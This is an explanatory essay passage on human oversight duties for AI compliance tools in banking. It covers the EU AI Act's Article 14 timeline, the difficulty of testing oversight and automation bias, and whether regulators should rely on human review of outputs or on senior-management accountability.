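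Article 14 does not apply yet. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Why the oversight duty is hard to verify

Once Article 14 applies, somebody will have to decide whether a firm's oversight is effective. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between two unsatisfactory methods. An inspector can use a checklist, which takes few resources but may not show whether the oversight works. Or someone can run an experiment with the firm's reviewers, which takes far more resources and depends heavily on the setting.

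For the share-sale tool, a checklist might cover whether reviewers had training, whether the screen has an override button and whether a policy mentions automation bias. A bank could pass all three checks even if its reviewers approved every wrong result. An experiment with planted errors would give much better evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes, but only for those reviewers, with that workload and that version of the tool. Langer and colleagues also ask when a firm should repeat such tests. A busy quarter or a new model could be a good reason.

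The clause on automation bias is even harder to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), point out that the provider only has to enable awareness of the bias. The Act does not directly require anyone to reduce it. They also argue that the focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For instance, a vendor can display a warning but can't stop a bank from giving each reviewer 200 cases a day.

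Proving that the bias caused a particular mistake may be impossible, because the reviewer may simply have misread the rule. Suppose reviewers who see the tool's answer accept 30 of 100 planted errors, while similar reviewers working alone make the same mistake in 20 of the 100 cases. If the tool never helps anyone avoid a mistake, it caused ten of the 30. But the records don't show which ten, so the chance that the tool caused any single error is only one in three.

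An inspector can therefore get useful evidence about a group of reviewers but very little about one decision. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on automation bias. This would help much more if the standards required error-detection results from realistic tests than if they required only training materials that describe the research.

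### The dispute over "human in the loop"

Some senior regulators doubt that human review of outputs is a good basis for governing AI. In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

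Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a speech on AI and financial stability on 30 June that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*, as quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). She was discussing autonomous agents in areas such as trading and payments, so her remark does not automatically apply to a tool that interprets regulations. Members of the Bank's AI consortium had similarly noted in February that keeping a human in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents.

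The practical objection to having a person review every payment is strong. If a bank checks 10,000 payments a day and a person spends one minute on each, the work takes about 167 hours a day, which requires 21 people working eight-hour days. One minute also leaves little time to consult the regulation. Agents make review harder because they take many steps between human decisions. Tolomia reported that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can work for hours without human intervention.

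Reviewing individual outputs can also put responsibility on the wrong person. The officer who approved a late share sale is easy to identify, but the person who bought the tool, skipped the validation or set the time target may be several levels higher. A rule that makes a senior manager answer for the whole process gives that manager a reason to fix these problems. It also lets the firm use better methods than approving each case, such as blind audits.

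Supporters of mandatory review argue first that accountability is a weak deterrent. A supervisor can hold a manager to account only after someone has found the breach, and Goldman Sachs's merged trades went unnoticed for more than eight years. After that long, the manager who approved a system may have moved on. Accountability also comes too late to stop a bank from wrongly freezing a customer's account. Ministers and senior officials were in charge of Robodebt, and hundreds of thousands of people still received unlawful demands.

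A fixed legal minimum also protects the review budget by making gradual cuts much harder. At the bank that tested ComplianceNLP, all the projected savings come from paying analysts for less review. A manager with only a general duty to act reasonably can persuade himself each year that a little less review is still reasonable.

Legislators can define such a minimum precisely. Article 14 does so for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. It generally forbids a deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule is far more specific than a duty to have effective oversight, and an inspector can check whether both people confirmed the match, but it does not guarantee that they looked carefully.

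Hong Kong combines management responsibility with human review of individual outputs. In a 2024 circular on generative AI language models, its Securities and Futures Commission made senior management responsible for how licensed firms use them. The Commission treats investment advice, recommendations and research as high-risk uses, where a wrong answer could quickly cost a client money. For these, it expects firms to have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user, and to test how much the output changes when the prompt does. For other uses, which would normally include internal compliance checks, it relies more on management and expects controls in proportion to the risk.

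The best time for a mandatory review of a compliance tool is when an interpretation is written into the code. Breeden's objection is much weaker at that point, because there are far fewer interpretations than cases. Li and colleagues' dataset, for example, has 1,159 compliance units. If a lawyer spent 15 minutes on each, the full review would take about 290 hours, or a little over seven working weeks. Difficult units would take longer, but the bank would need to repeat the work only when the rule or the code changed.

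A supervisor could make that approval compulsory without asking anyone to approve each payment or share sale. It could also require a blind audit of cases the tool passed, since a manager accountable for missed violations needs some way to learn about them. Individual approval would still make sense before a bank freezes an account or demands money, because a mistake would harm the customer until someone corrected it.
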